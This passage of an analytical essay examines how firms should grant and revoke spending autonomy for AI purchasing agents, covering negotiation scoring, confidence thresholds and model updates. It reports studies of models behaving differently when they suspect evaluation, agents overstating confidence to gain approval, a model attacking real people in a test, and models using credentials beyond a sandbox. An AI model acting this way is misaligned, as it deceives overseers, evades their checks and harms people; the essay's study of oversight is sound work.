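Safe schemes for graduated autonomy also rely on taking authority away quickly. Shajari describes authority as a "reversible governance state", and a firm whose system cuts a limit from $2,000 to $60 after an alarm has good reason to want authority to be reversible. The firm could still promise not to cut the limit without evidence of a problem. That promise isn't enough for the reward in Li and colleagues' model, which requires that the agent keep full authority even when there is evidence that it is misusing it.

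A promise to the provider is easier to believe, because the provider can sue or take its business elsewhere. The contract might say that after a year with losses below an agreed figure, the firm will either raise the limit or pay the extra fees that a higher limit would have brought. But a firm that can pay, unlike the one in Li and colleagues' model, has less need to use authority as a reward. A $9,000 bonus would motivate the provider as much as the higher limit in the earlier example, and the manager could keep setting the limit based on the evidence. The bonus would still encourage gambling if it depended on visible success, as bonuses do in Deb and colleagues' model.

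### Scoring a negotiation

Whether the firm offers a bonus or a higher limit, it needs some way to measure performance. With an ordinary purchase, it usually finds out whether the seller delivered. A negotiated price is harder to judge because the firm never sees the lowest price the supplier would have accepted.

Suppose the firm can always buy a service elsewhere for $10,000. One agent pays $9,000 to a supplier who would have accepted $8,800. Another pays $8,500 to a supplier who would have accepted $6,000. The second agent has the better record because it saved $1,500 rather than $1,000, but it could have saved another $2,500, while the first could have saved only another $200.

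A record of closed deals also leaves out the negotiations that failed. Say a supplier's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $6,000 and $10,000. The agent makes one final offer, p, and if the supplier refuses, the firm pays $10,000 elsewhere. The average saving per negotiation is

(10,000 − p)(p − 6,000)/4,000,

which is highest at an offer of $8,000.

| Final offer | Negotiations that close | Saving per closed deal | Saving per negotiation |
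| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $7,000 | 25% | $3,000 | $750 |
| $8,000 | 50% | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| $9,000 | 75% | $1,000 | $750 |
| $9,500 | 87.5% | $500 | $438 |

A firm that promotes agents for closing deals will favour the $9,500 offer, which saves the least. If it promotes them for the average saving on closed deals, it will favour the $7,000 offer. It should instead average the savings over all negotiations, counting each failed one as zero. Pactum's published figures cover only completed negotiations, so they can't be used to calculate this average.

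Even the right average depends partly on which suppliers the agent faces. If another agent's suppliers have minimum prices between $8,000 and $10,000, its best offer is $9,000, which saves $500 per negotiation. The agent in the table saves $750 by offering $9,000 when it should offer $8,000, so it has a better record than the other agent despite negotiating worse.

The firm could assign suppliers to agents at random, so that luck evens out over time. To tell the $8,000 offer from the $9,000 one, it would need about 76 negotiations of each kind, enough to make the $1,000 gap twice its standard error. A retailer with thousands of small suppliers can manage that, but a firm that signs four strategic contracts a year can't.

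Measuring savings against the supplier's opening quote is worse. If a supplier opens at $12,000 and settles at $9,500, the agent appears to have saved $2,500, although the firm could have had the service for $10,000 anyway. Asking suppliers afterwards what they would have accepted won't help much, since they expect to negotiate with the firm again. Simulated suppliers with a known minimum price solve this problem, but the agent may notice the simulation and negotiate differently.

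### Behavior under observation

The learning argument doesn't depend on any of the first four premises, but it does assume that the agent's record predicts what the agent will do next. The manager builds that record while people are checking the agent's orders, and they usually check fewer orders once the limit is higher. Learning therefore requires the agent to behave later as it did under observation.

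The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found reason to worry about this in December 2026. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The finding comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the figure comes from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

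A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it and behave no differently. Anthropic used a measure closer to behavior, looking in Mythos 5.2's internal states for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and letting that shape a concrete choice. It found them in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how far this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

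Two other works from November 2026 do measure an effect. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar real use, on long tasks where the agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions.

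peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a test environment that tempts models to cheat, and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative. It may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because a line about measuring behavior also hints at what the test is for.

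If a purchasing agent did worse under observation, as Hsu and Arnesen's models did, the firm would only raise its limit too slowly. An agent that does worse when unobserved is more dangerous. Suppose 300 clean orders have brought the estimated failure rate down to 0.25 per cent, but the manager sees a 10 per cent chance that the agent will fail on 6 per cent of orders once reviews stop. Her estimate for unreviewed orders is then 0.825 per cent, and the limit rule gives about $600 instead of $2,000. More clean orders under review won't remove this doubt, because an agent that fails only without review would produce them too. Even if the observed failure rate fell to zero, the limit couldn't rise above about $830.

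She can get better evidence in conditions that the agent can't tell apart from ordinary work. If a reviewer picks orders at random after the agent has placed them, the agent can't have treated those orders differently from the rest. It may still respond to the overall chance of a check, so the reviewer should keep sampling at the rate she plans to use after the promotion. She can also compare the failure rate in this sample with the rate from when a person approved every order. Hsu and Arnesen say they are starting to track the equivalent gap directly.

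An agent's failures under observation should be discounted less than its successes. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during an AISI cybersecurity test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated versions of the test, the model often decided on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Likewise, a purchasing agent that overpays because it thinks an order is only a trial should have its spending limit lowered, since it could make the same mistake about a real order.

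### Autonomy that depends on reported confidence

A firm can ask the agent how sure it is about each new order, instead of relying only on past orders. The agent might be allowed to place an order without approval only if it reports at least 90 per cent confidence. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that, if confidence in some of the most useful actions is below the threshold, no agent under such a rule can always choose the most useful action, always report its confidence accurately and always act without approval.

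A simple example shows the impossibility. If the best order has an 80 per cent chance of success, an accurate report is 0.8 and the rule blocks the order. The agent can ask for approval, overstate the chance as 0.9 and go ahead, or buy something less useful from a supplier with a 95 per cent chance of delivering.

The more substantial result concerns the incentive to exaggerate. Let p be the true chance of success, r the confidence the agent reports, q(r) the chance of approval and R the value of the action. Leaving out a term that the report can't affect, the agent's payoff is

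−w_C(r − p)² + w_A q(r)R,

where w_C and w_A are the weights on accuracy and autonomy. The first part is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities, and on its own it would make an accurate report the best choice. With a sharp approval threshold t, an agent whose true chance is below t gains by reporting t whenever

w_A R > w_C(t − p)².

Take a threshold of 0.9, with w_C = 1, w_A = 0.04 and R = 1.

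| True chance of success | Payoff from an accurate report | Payoff from reporting 0.9 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.65 | 0 | –0.0225 | Reports 0.65, blocked |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.0175 | Reports 0.9, approved |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.0375 | Reports 0.9, approved |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.0375 | Reports 0.95, approved |

The agent exaggerates for every order with a true chance between 0.7 and 0.9. This need not lead to bad approvals. If the firm is happy with any order that has at least a 70 per cent chance of success, it can set a threshold of 0.9 and approve exactly those orders, even though many of the reports are false. Lovén and colleagues show that the principal should set the threshold √(w_A R/w_C), here 0.2, above the standard she wants.

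The correction stops working when the firm's standard is high. A firm that wants at least a 90 per cent chance would need a threshold of 110 per cent, which is impossible. Even if it demanded complete certainty, the agent would claim certainty for every order with a true chance of 80 per cent or more. The correction also assumes that R is the same for every order and that the firm knows how much weight the agent puts on approval, and neither is likely in purchasing.

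The proof that the agent will exaggerate assumes that it knows its true chance of success, that the firm doesn't, and that the agent gains from approval. It doesn't require the model to want autonomy in any human sense. Lovén and colleagues interpret this gain as a description of training. If training rewards completed tasks but not blocked ones, it will favour reports that clear the threshold. This partly answers the doubt about premise 1, because training can make a model act as though it valued approval. But the model then exaggerates its confidence without improving its orders. An experiment with 540 configurations supported all five of their hypotheses, and they repeated it on two further families of open-weight models. How much a commercial purchasing agent exaggerates will depend on its training, which its customers usually can't inspect.

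The model covers a single decision, so it leaves out the possibility of checking the agent's reports against its track record. If the agent reports a 90 per cent chance of success for orders that succeed only 80 per cent of the time, about 600 such orders are enough to detect the exaggeration, with less than a 5 per cent chance of missing it and less than a 5 per cent chance of flagging an accurate agent. Detecting an exaggeration half as large takes about four times as many orders.

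An agent's reported confidence can match its average success rate and still be useless. Suppose half the agent's orders have a 99 per cent chance of success and the other half 83 per cent. An agent that reports 91 per cent for all of them will be right on average and will clear the threshold every time, but the firm can't tell from the reports which orders are riskier.

Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions, both of which give up some autonomy. With enforced commitment, the firm decides in advance which tasks the agent may do alone and sends the rest to a competent delegate, such as a person or a stronger model. If 20 per cent of the orders fall below the threshold, the agent handles the other 80 per cent, and the firm loses nothing on the rest because the delegate handles them. The agent would still gain by exaggerating, so this works only if something reliably prevents departures from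 the agreed policy.

Alternatively, a separate critic can report the confidence. The critic needs the same information as the agent, and its training must reward only accuracy, so that it isn't trained to exaggerate. In this version nobody carries out the blocked orders, and the firm loses whatever they were worth. The critic must also be precise near the threshold. If its typical error doubles from one percentage point to two, roughly twice as many substandard orders get through. If a firm buys both the agent and the critic from a provider paid by volume, it must also consider how the provider trained the critic, since the provider earns more when the critic approves more orders.

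## When the agent is replaced by a new version

Learning from a record makes sense only if the agent's type lasts long enough for the record to reveal it. A human buyer's competence usually changes slowly enough. An AI purchasing agent's competence can change overnight, because the provider can switch it to a new version, meaning a different fixed state of the underlying model, while the agent keeps its name, instructions, memory and spending limit. After such an update, the record stays attached to the name even though the version that earned it is gone, whereas an operator that abandons a name after a theft discards the record on purpose.

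### Carrying over, discounting and resetting

A manager who learns of an update can choose among three basic policies. She can carry the old record over in full, discount it so that old purchases count for less than new ones, or reset it and return to the belief she held before the agent bought anything.

After 300 clean purchases, the manager's belief about the purchasing agent was Beta(1, 399), which gave a failure rate of 0.25 per cent and a limit of $2,000. If all the evidence carries over to the new version, the limit stays at $2,000. If half the evidence counts, she adds 150 clean purchases to her starting belief instead of 300, which gives Beta(1, 249), a failure rate of 0.4 per cent and a limit of $1,250. If she goes back to her starting belief, the limit is $500.

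The share of the old evidence that should count is hard to judge, and the manager may find it easier to estimate how likely the update is to have changed the agent. Suppose she sees an 80 per cent chance that the failure rate is unchanged and a 20 per cent chance that the new version is a fresh draw from the prior, in which case she knows no more about it than about any newcomer. Her estimate of the failure rate is then 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 per cent, so the limit is again $1,250.

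The two methods give different limits once the new version starts buying.

| Policy | Limit at the update | After 300 more clean purchases | If the first purchase fails instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full carry-over | $2,000 | $3,500 | $1,003 |
| Half the evidence counts | $1,250 | $2,750 | $627 |
| 20% chance of a fresh draw | $1,250 | $3,260 | $403 |
| Reset | $500 | $2,000 | $252 |

If the manager allows for a fresh draw, each new purchase helps her work out whether the update changed the agent, whereas if she just counts half the old evidence, it only adds to the tally. A month without failures lowers the probability of a fresh draw from 20 to about 10 per cent, which restores most of the old record's value. A failure on the first purchase raises the probability from 20 to 50 per cent, because a fresh draw is four times as likely to fail as the old version was.

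The gap between the two methods grows with the length of the old record. If the old version had made 30,000 clean purchases, counting half of them would give a limit of $75,500. Assuming a 20 per cent chance of a fresh draw would give a starting limit of at most $2,500, however long the old record is, because that chance alone adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. The fresh-draw method therefore suits an update that may have replaced the whole model, while a discount is easier to defend for a series of small adjustments that each make the old purchases slightly less relevant.

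The manager can also learn how risky updates are. Suppose her initial estimate of 20 per cent carries as much weight as having seen five updates, one of which changed the agent. After five more updates with no noticeable change, she would put the risk at 10 per cent and start the next version at about $1,540. But each update gives her only one observation, and at one update every four months, five take 20 months.

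### The race between evidence and updates

The firm needs 2,995 purchases without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. At 300 purchases a month, that takes ten months. If the provider updates the agent every four months and the manager resets the record each time, no version makes more than 1,200 purchases. Even if none of them fails, the firm can only show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 400.

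Discounting past evidence at each update doesn't solve this. If half the evidence carries over each time, the record builds up over several versions but never exceeds the equivalent of 2,400 clean purchases. The agent could reach 2,995 only if at least 60 per cent carried over, and at 60 per cent it would get there only just before an update. If nothing carried over, the firm would have to make 750 purchases a month to reach the target on the last day of each version's life.

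These figures also hold only if there are no failures. A version with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the target rate, has only about a 22 per cent chance of making 2,995 purchases without a failure.

These figures also assume that purchases are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which one failure can make the next more likely. If half of all failures are followed immediately by another, the paper's formula gives a requirement of about 5,980 clean purchases, or 20 months.

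Frequent updates matter much less to a firm that cares only about average losses, because 1,200 clean purchases after a reset raise the agent's limit from $500 to $6,500 within four months. Only a firm that needs assurance against a bad surprise would see its agent replaced before the agent could build a long enough record.

Pooling evidence could help such a firm. If 100 customers each made 300 purchases a month, together they would reach 2,995 in about three days. But the pooled record would cover other firms' instructions and suppliers, and three days is too short to find out whether most of the goods arrived. The provider would probably also compile the record.

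### How much versions differ

An update can greatly change an agent's behavior. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from outside systems. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). A firm that judged Mythos 5.2 by the record of Mythos 5 would be too strict with it. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, did so in 3.3 per cent of scenarios, so a firm switching from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2 would see almost no change on this measure.

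An update can also make the track record less informative if the newer model reacts more strongly to being measured, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in peralice's tests.

It isn't always clear which version a piece of evidence is about. The evaluator METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. But it made those observations in September, seven weeks before the release, on a snapshot its later report calls "Model 3 Early".

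One product can also contain several models. When safeguards in Fable 5.2 block a request about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic answers with an older Opus model. Pogorelec reports that early tests found about 40 per cent fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1. A laboratory's purchasing agent that moves to Fable 5.2 might therefore change in two ways at once, with a new model placing most of its orders and the older Opus model placing fewer than before.

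A new version can score higher on average and still have lost some of the old version's strengths. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5 found 81.3 per cent. Mythos 5.2 therefore missed about 190, and these averages don't show whether Opus 5.5 found all, some or none of those.

The same thing can happen in purchasing. Suppose the old version failed on 0.25 per cent of both domestic and foreign orders, and the new one fails on 0.1 per cent of domestic orders and 1 per cent of foreign ones. If a tenth of orders are foreign, the average failure rate falls to 0.19 per cent, and the limit under the rule rises from $2,000 to about $2,630. But the right limit for foreign orders has dropped to $500.

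### Replacing a system with a better one

Safety engineers have long had to decide how much confidence an old system's record justifies in a replacement that is supposed to be better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues note in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020) that regulators already accept informal arguments from the safety of the old system to the safety of the new one. The US Food and Drug Administration offers simplified approval to a medical device that is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and French law requires a change to a railway to leave it at least as safe as before.

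Littlewood and colleagues make the argument precise with a number c, the assessor's confidence that the new system fails no more often than the old one. They then apply conservative Bayesian inference, drawing the conclusion from the least favourable prior that fits her stated beliefs. If she knows that the old system's failure rate was p, the worst-case expected rate for the new one, before any testing, is

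cp + (1 − c).

The second term assumes that if the new system is worse, it fails every time. A manager who knew that the old purchasing agent failed on 0.25 per cent of orders, and was 90 per cent confident that the new version was no worse, would calculate a worst-case failure rate of 10.2 per cent and set a limit of $49. She would need to be 99.2 per cent confident in the update to match the $500 limit given to an agent with no record. The agent with no record gets a higher limit because its starting belief, Beta(1, 99), makes it very unlikely that the agent almost always fails, while c alone doesn't.

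A little testing quickly changes the results. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the old system's failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, and 90 per cent confident that the new one is no worse. The last column applies the purchasing firm's limit rule.

| Clean runs by the new system | Worst-case expected failure rate | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11.1% | $45 |
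| 10 | 0.51% | $975 |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | $4,810 |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | $5,000 |

Ten clean runs make a hopeless system very unlikely. After that the estimate falls more slowly, and it can never go below 0.1 per cent. On the most cautious assumption, the old version failed exactly 1 time in 1,000 and the new one is exactly as good, and no clean record can rule this out. The purchasing agent's 300 clean purchases show only that the old version's failure rate was below about 1 in 100. If that is all the manager can say about the old version, the worst-case limit can never exceed $500, which is what a reset would give her on the first day.

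She can get past this floor by stating her beliefs about the old version as a full distribution, such as Beta(1, 399), which includes some chance that it was much better than the bound. Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the same distribution as her prior for the new version is optimistic, even if she is certain that the new version is no worse.

The error is small at first but grows. By their method, the worst case allows a limit of about $3,410 instead of $3,500 after 300 clean purchases from the new version, and about $11,100 instead of $17,000 after 3,000. This happens because an improvement can make a bad agent harder to detect. If the old version had a high failure rate, a similar new one would soon fail, but one that was somewhat better, though still not good, could make many purchases without failing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns more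 generally that no single prior is the cautious choice for every question.

Using the old system's record reduces the testing a new version needs only when confidence that the update made nothing worse is very high. At lower confidence, it can require more testing than ignoring the old system. In another example, an assessor who is 90 per cent confident of no deterioration needs 100,000 failure-free runs to support a failure rate of about 1.1 in 10,000. A standard calculation at 99 per cent confidence, which ignores the old system, needs 40,394 runs for the same rate. If the assessor is certain of no deterioration, 100,000 runs support a rate of 2.6 in 100,000, for which the standard calculation needs about 175,000.

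Littlewood and colleagues suggest that adding a safety check to an otherwise unchanged system can justify high confidence (c) that the new version is no worse than the old one, though the check may introduce a fault of its own. For an ordinary bug fix, they suggest 0.5 as a cautious figure, because programmers' fixes work more often than they make things worse. Retraining a model can change its behavior in ways nobody intended, so it justifies less confidence than adding a check does.

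The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to a new environment. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4 in the mistaken belief that conditions would be no harsher. A firm that installs a new version and gives it harder orders in the same week can rely on the old track record only if the new version is no less reliable than the old one and the harder orders don't make failures more likely.

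### Letting old evidence expire

Mittal's proposal is the strictest. When a provider changes the model, the old evidence of the agent's reliability expires and the agent must prove itself again. In his design for networks of agents, each agent publishes its reliability, the evidence for it, the model version that produced that evidence and an expiry date. An agent might advertise a reliability of 0.91 from version 3.2, valid for 30 days. Mittal wants to stop providers from silently swapping the model behind an unchanged advertisement.

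The proposal is conceptual, with no experiments. Its great advantage is that nobody has to judge how similar two versions are. In the purchasing example, though, it amounts to the reset policy, so the updates every four months would again arrive before the agent had earned wider discretion. It also treats a corrected typo in the instructions the same as a new model, unless someone decides which changes count.

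### Measuring drift

Whether old evidence should expire depends on whether the agent's behavior has changed, which a firm can test. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) keep an agent's instructions and memory the same, replace only the model, and compare the agent's decisions before and after. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, they also run the same model twice in separate sessions. A difference between the old and new models counts as drift only if it is statistically significant and larger than the difference between those two runs.

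The study tested this with three open-weight models, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each model first stated how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose an action in a workplace scenario where some of the options broke the rules, and finally faced a challenge to its decision. There were 96 of these three-step items across 12 regulated fields. Each model completed every item five times under each of four conditions, making 5,760 runs in total, and a separate model judged the results.

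| Swap | Difference in compliance after the challenge | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 points | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 points | –1.8 to 3.5 |

Of the three differences, only the first two count as drift. GLM broke the rules in 6.2 per cent of runs, more than twice Gemma's 2.9 per cent. If these were failure rates on purchases, replacing Gemma with GLM would cut the agent's limit by more than half.

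Every model stated a strong commitment to the rules in every run, so asking the models about their intentions would have revealed none of this. Adding a note to the agent's memory that its model had changed but its values hadn't made no significant difference.

A memory file describing the agent's principles and three occasions when it had resisted pressure raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no significant effect on the other two models. Gemma complied most often of the three with the file, but would have fallen behind GLM without it. A firm that has spent a year refining an agent's instructions may therefore find them much less effective with the next model.

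Kang and colleagues cite work by Goyal and Ray on how well agents' memory carries over after a model upgrade. Records with fixed fields transferred reliably, while compressed notes in ordinary language shifted accuracy by 9 to 13 points, depending on the direction of the move. This is a reason to store a purchasing log as a table.

The experiment swapped models from different companies, whereas most updates replace a model with a newer one from the same provider. It also gave all the agents the same fixed memory, not one built up by working with a particular model. The interval for the second pair barely excludes zero, and Kang and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The third result doesn't show that GLM and DeepSeek behave identically, because a test with 480 runs per condition could easily miss a rise in the failure rate from 0.25 to 1 per cent. That rise would cut the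 purchasing limit from $2,000 to $500.

An agent's score also depends on which model grades it. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, built a benchmark for agents that keep their identity and memory when the underlying model is replaced, and suggest running the same questions before and after a migration. When they switched the grader from GPT-6 Astra to a Claude model, the average score for the same answers fell by 12.5 points. A firm that updates its purchasing agent and its reviewing software together could mistake stricter grading for a decline in the agent's performance.

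### What a firm can do about updates

The manager can't apply any policy to an update she doesn't know about, so the firm's contract should require notice of changes to the agent's model, instructions, tools or safeguards. Notice is most useful if the old version stays available for a while, so that the firm has time to test the new one. The firm can also regularly give the agent test orders with known right answers, to catch changes it wasn't told about. Mittal recommends this kind of test to callers before they trust an agent with real work.

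One test is to replay past orders through both versions. Suppose the new version corrects 12 of the old one's mistakes over 1,000 orders and makes 4 new ones. If the versions were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 4 per cent of the time, so the manager has fair evidence of a net improvement. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) scores comparisons this way, as gains minus losses, and notes that a test can show that a change helps on balance without establishing a positive lower bound on the size of the gain. Averages from small samples are even weaker evidence. In an image-recognition example in *SGM* (2025), a modified system scored 2.35 points better on average over 25 paired runs, but the lower confidence bounds on the gain stayed below zero.

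The manager should look at the 4 new mistakes separately. If all of them are on foreign orders, the new version handles those orders worse than the old one did, and the net score doesn't show it.

The agent's 300 clean purchases contain no failures, so replaying them can show whether the new version makes new mistakes but not whether it corrects old ones. The firm should also replay rejected orders, near misses and some unfamiliar cases. Like shadow mode, replay can't show whether a supplier that nobody used would have delivered. If the firm replays the same cases at every update, some bad version will eventually pass by luck. If each bad update has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 40 per cent.

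The firm can compare real outcomes by running the two versions side by side on live orders. If it assigns orders at random, it needs about 1,360 orders per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.25 to 1 per cent. At 300 purchases a month that takes nine months, by which time the provider would have issued two more updates. The firm could instead have both versions propose a choice for every order and send only the disagreements to a person. If they disagree on 5 per cent of orders, she has 15 to examine each month. But both versions may make the same mistake, and she would not see those orders. Mittal warns that agents with the same training data tend to fail on the same inputs, and successive versions from one provider probably share much of their training data.

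None of these tests can settle the matter quickly, so a lower limit per order is useful while they run. It affects few orders if most are small, and small orders still produce evidence. The firm should also cap total spending per day. A new version that misreads a currency will get every affected order wrong, and at ten orders a day, a $1,250 limit still puts $12,500 at risk before anyone looks. A cap of $4,000 a day for the first fortnight would limit the loss even if every order failed.

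Limits enforced outside the model are the only safeguard here that an update leaves intact. A payment system that refuses orders above $2,000 will do so whichever version of the agent places them. Such a limit caps the loss on each order but doesn't make the orders any better. It also works only if the agent isn't able to bypass it. Given how often Mythos 5 used credentials from outside its weakened sandbox, a spending limit is unreliable if the agent can find the finance director's card details in a shared folder.

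A firm could preserve the agent's record by refusing all updates, but it would miss improvements and keep the old version's known faults. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, the new versions are cheaper than 5.1 and up to 30 per cent faster.

### Who pays when the record is lost

If a new version damages the old one's track record, the firm loses money on failed orders and the provider loses fees when the manager cuts the limit. The model that earned the record loses nothing, and the provider decides when to update, so a reward for protecting the record has to go to the provider to have any effect.

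Full carry-over lets the provider exploit a good record. Suppose an agent has 5 failures in 2,000 purchases and a $2,000 limit, and the provider switches to a cheaper model that fails on 1 per cent of orders. After another 300 purchases with three failures, the tally is 8 in 2,300. The limit is still about $1,440, almost three times what the new version's failure rate justifies, because the old version's purchases dominate the tally. A manager who had allowed a 20 per cent chance of a fresh draw would have cut the limit to about $815.

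Resets protect the firm but penalise providers that improve their models. Suppose the firm caps the limit at $2,000, and the agent spends $200,000 a month at that limit and $100,000 a month at $500. With a fee of 1 per cent, a reset initially costs the provider $1,000 a month. The limit recovers over a clean month of 300 purchases, so the total loss is about $500 per customer, or $250,000 across 500 customers. A small safety fix may not be worth that much to the provider, which then has a reason to delay it, bundle it with other changes or not announce it.

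The penalty is much larger if the firm grants a high limit only after 2,995 clean purchases. A provider that leaves its model unchanged reaches that number in ten months, while one that improves its model every four months never reaches it. Customers would then be rewarding providers for not improving their models.

A firm can make providers less reluctant to announce updates by discounting an agent's record less when the update comes with evidence. For example, a provider might lose a fifth of its record instead of all of it if it supplies replay results and keeps the old version running for comparison, which gives it a reason to do both. The firm can also separate the provider's reward from the agent's limit. It could cut the limit to $500 at each update and, once the new version has earned back the $2,000 limit, pay the provider the $500 in fees it lost. A provider would then lose little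 by announcing an update it expected to do well, but couldn't count on the payment if it expected failures.
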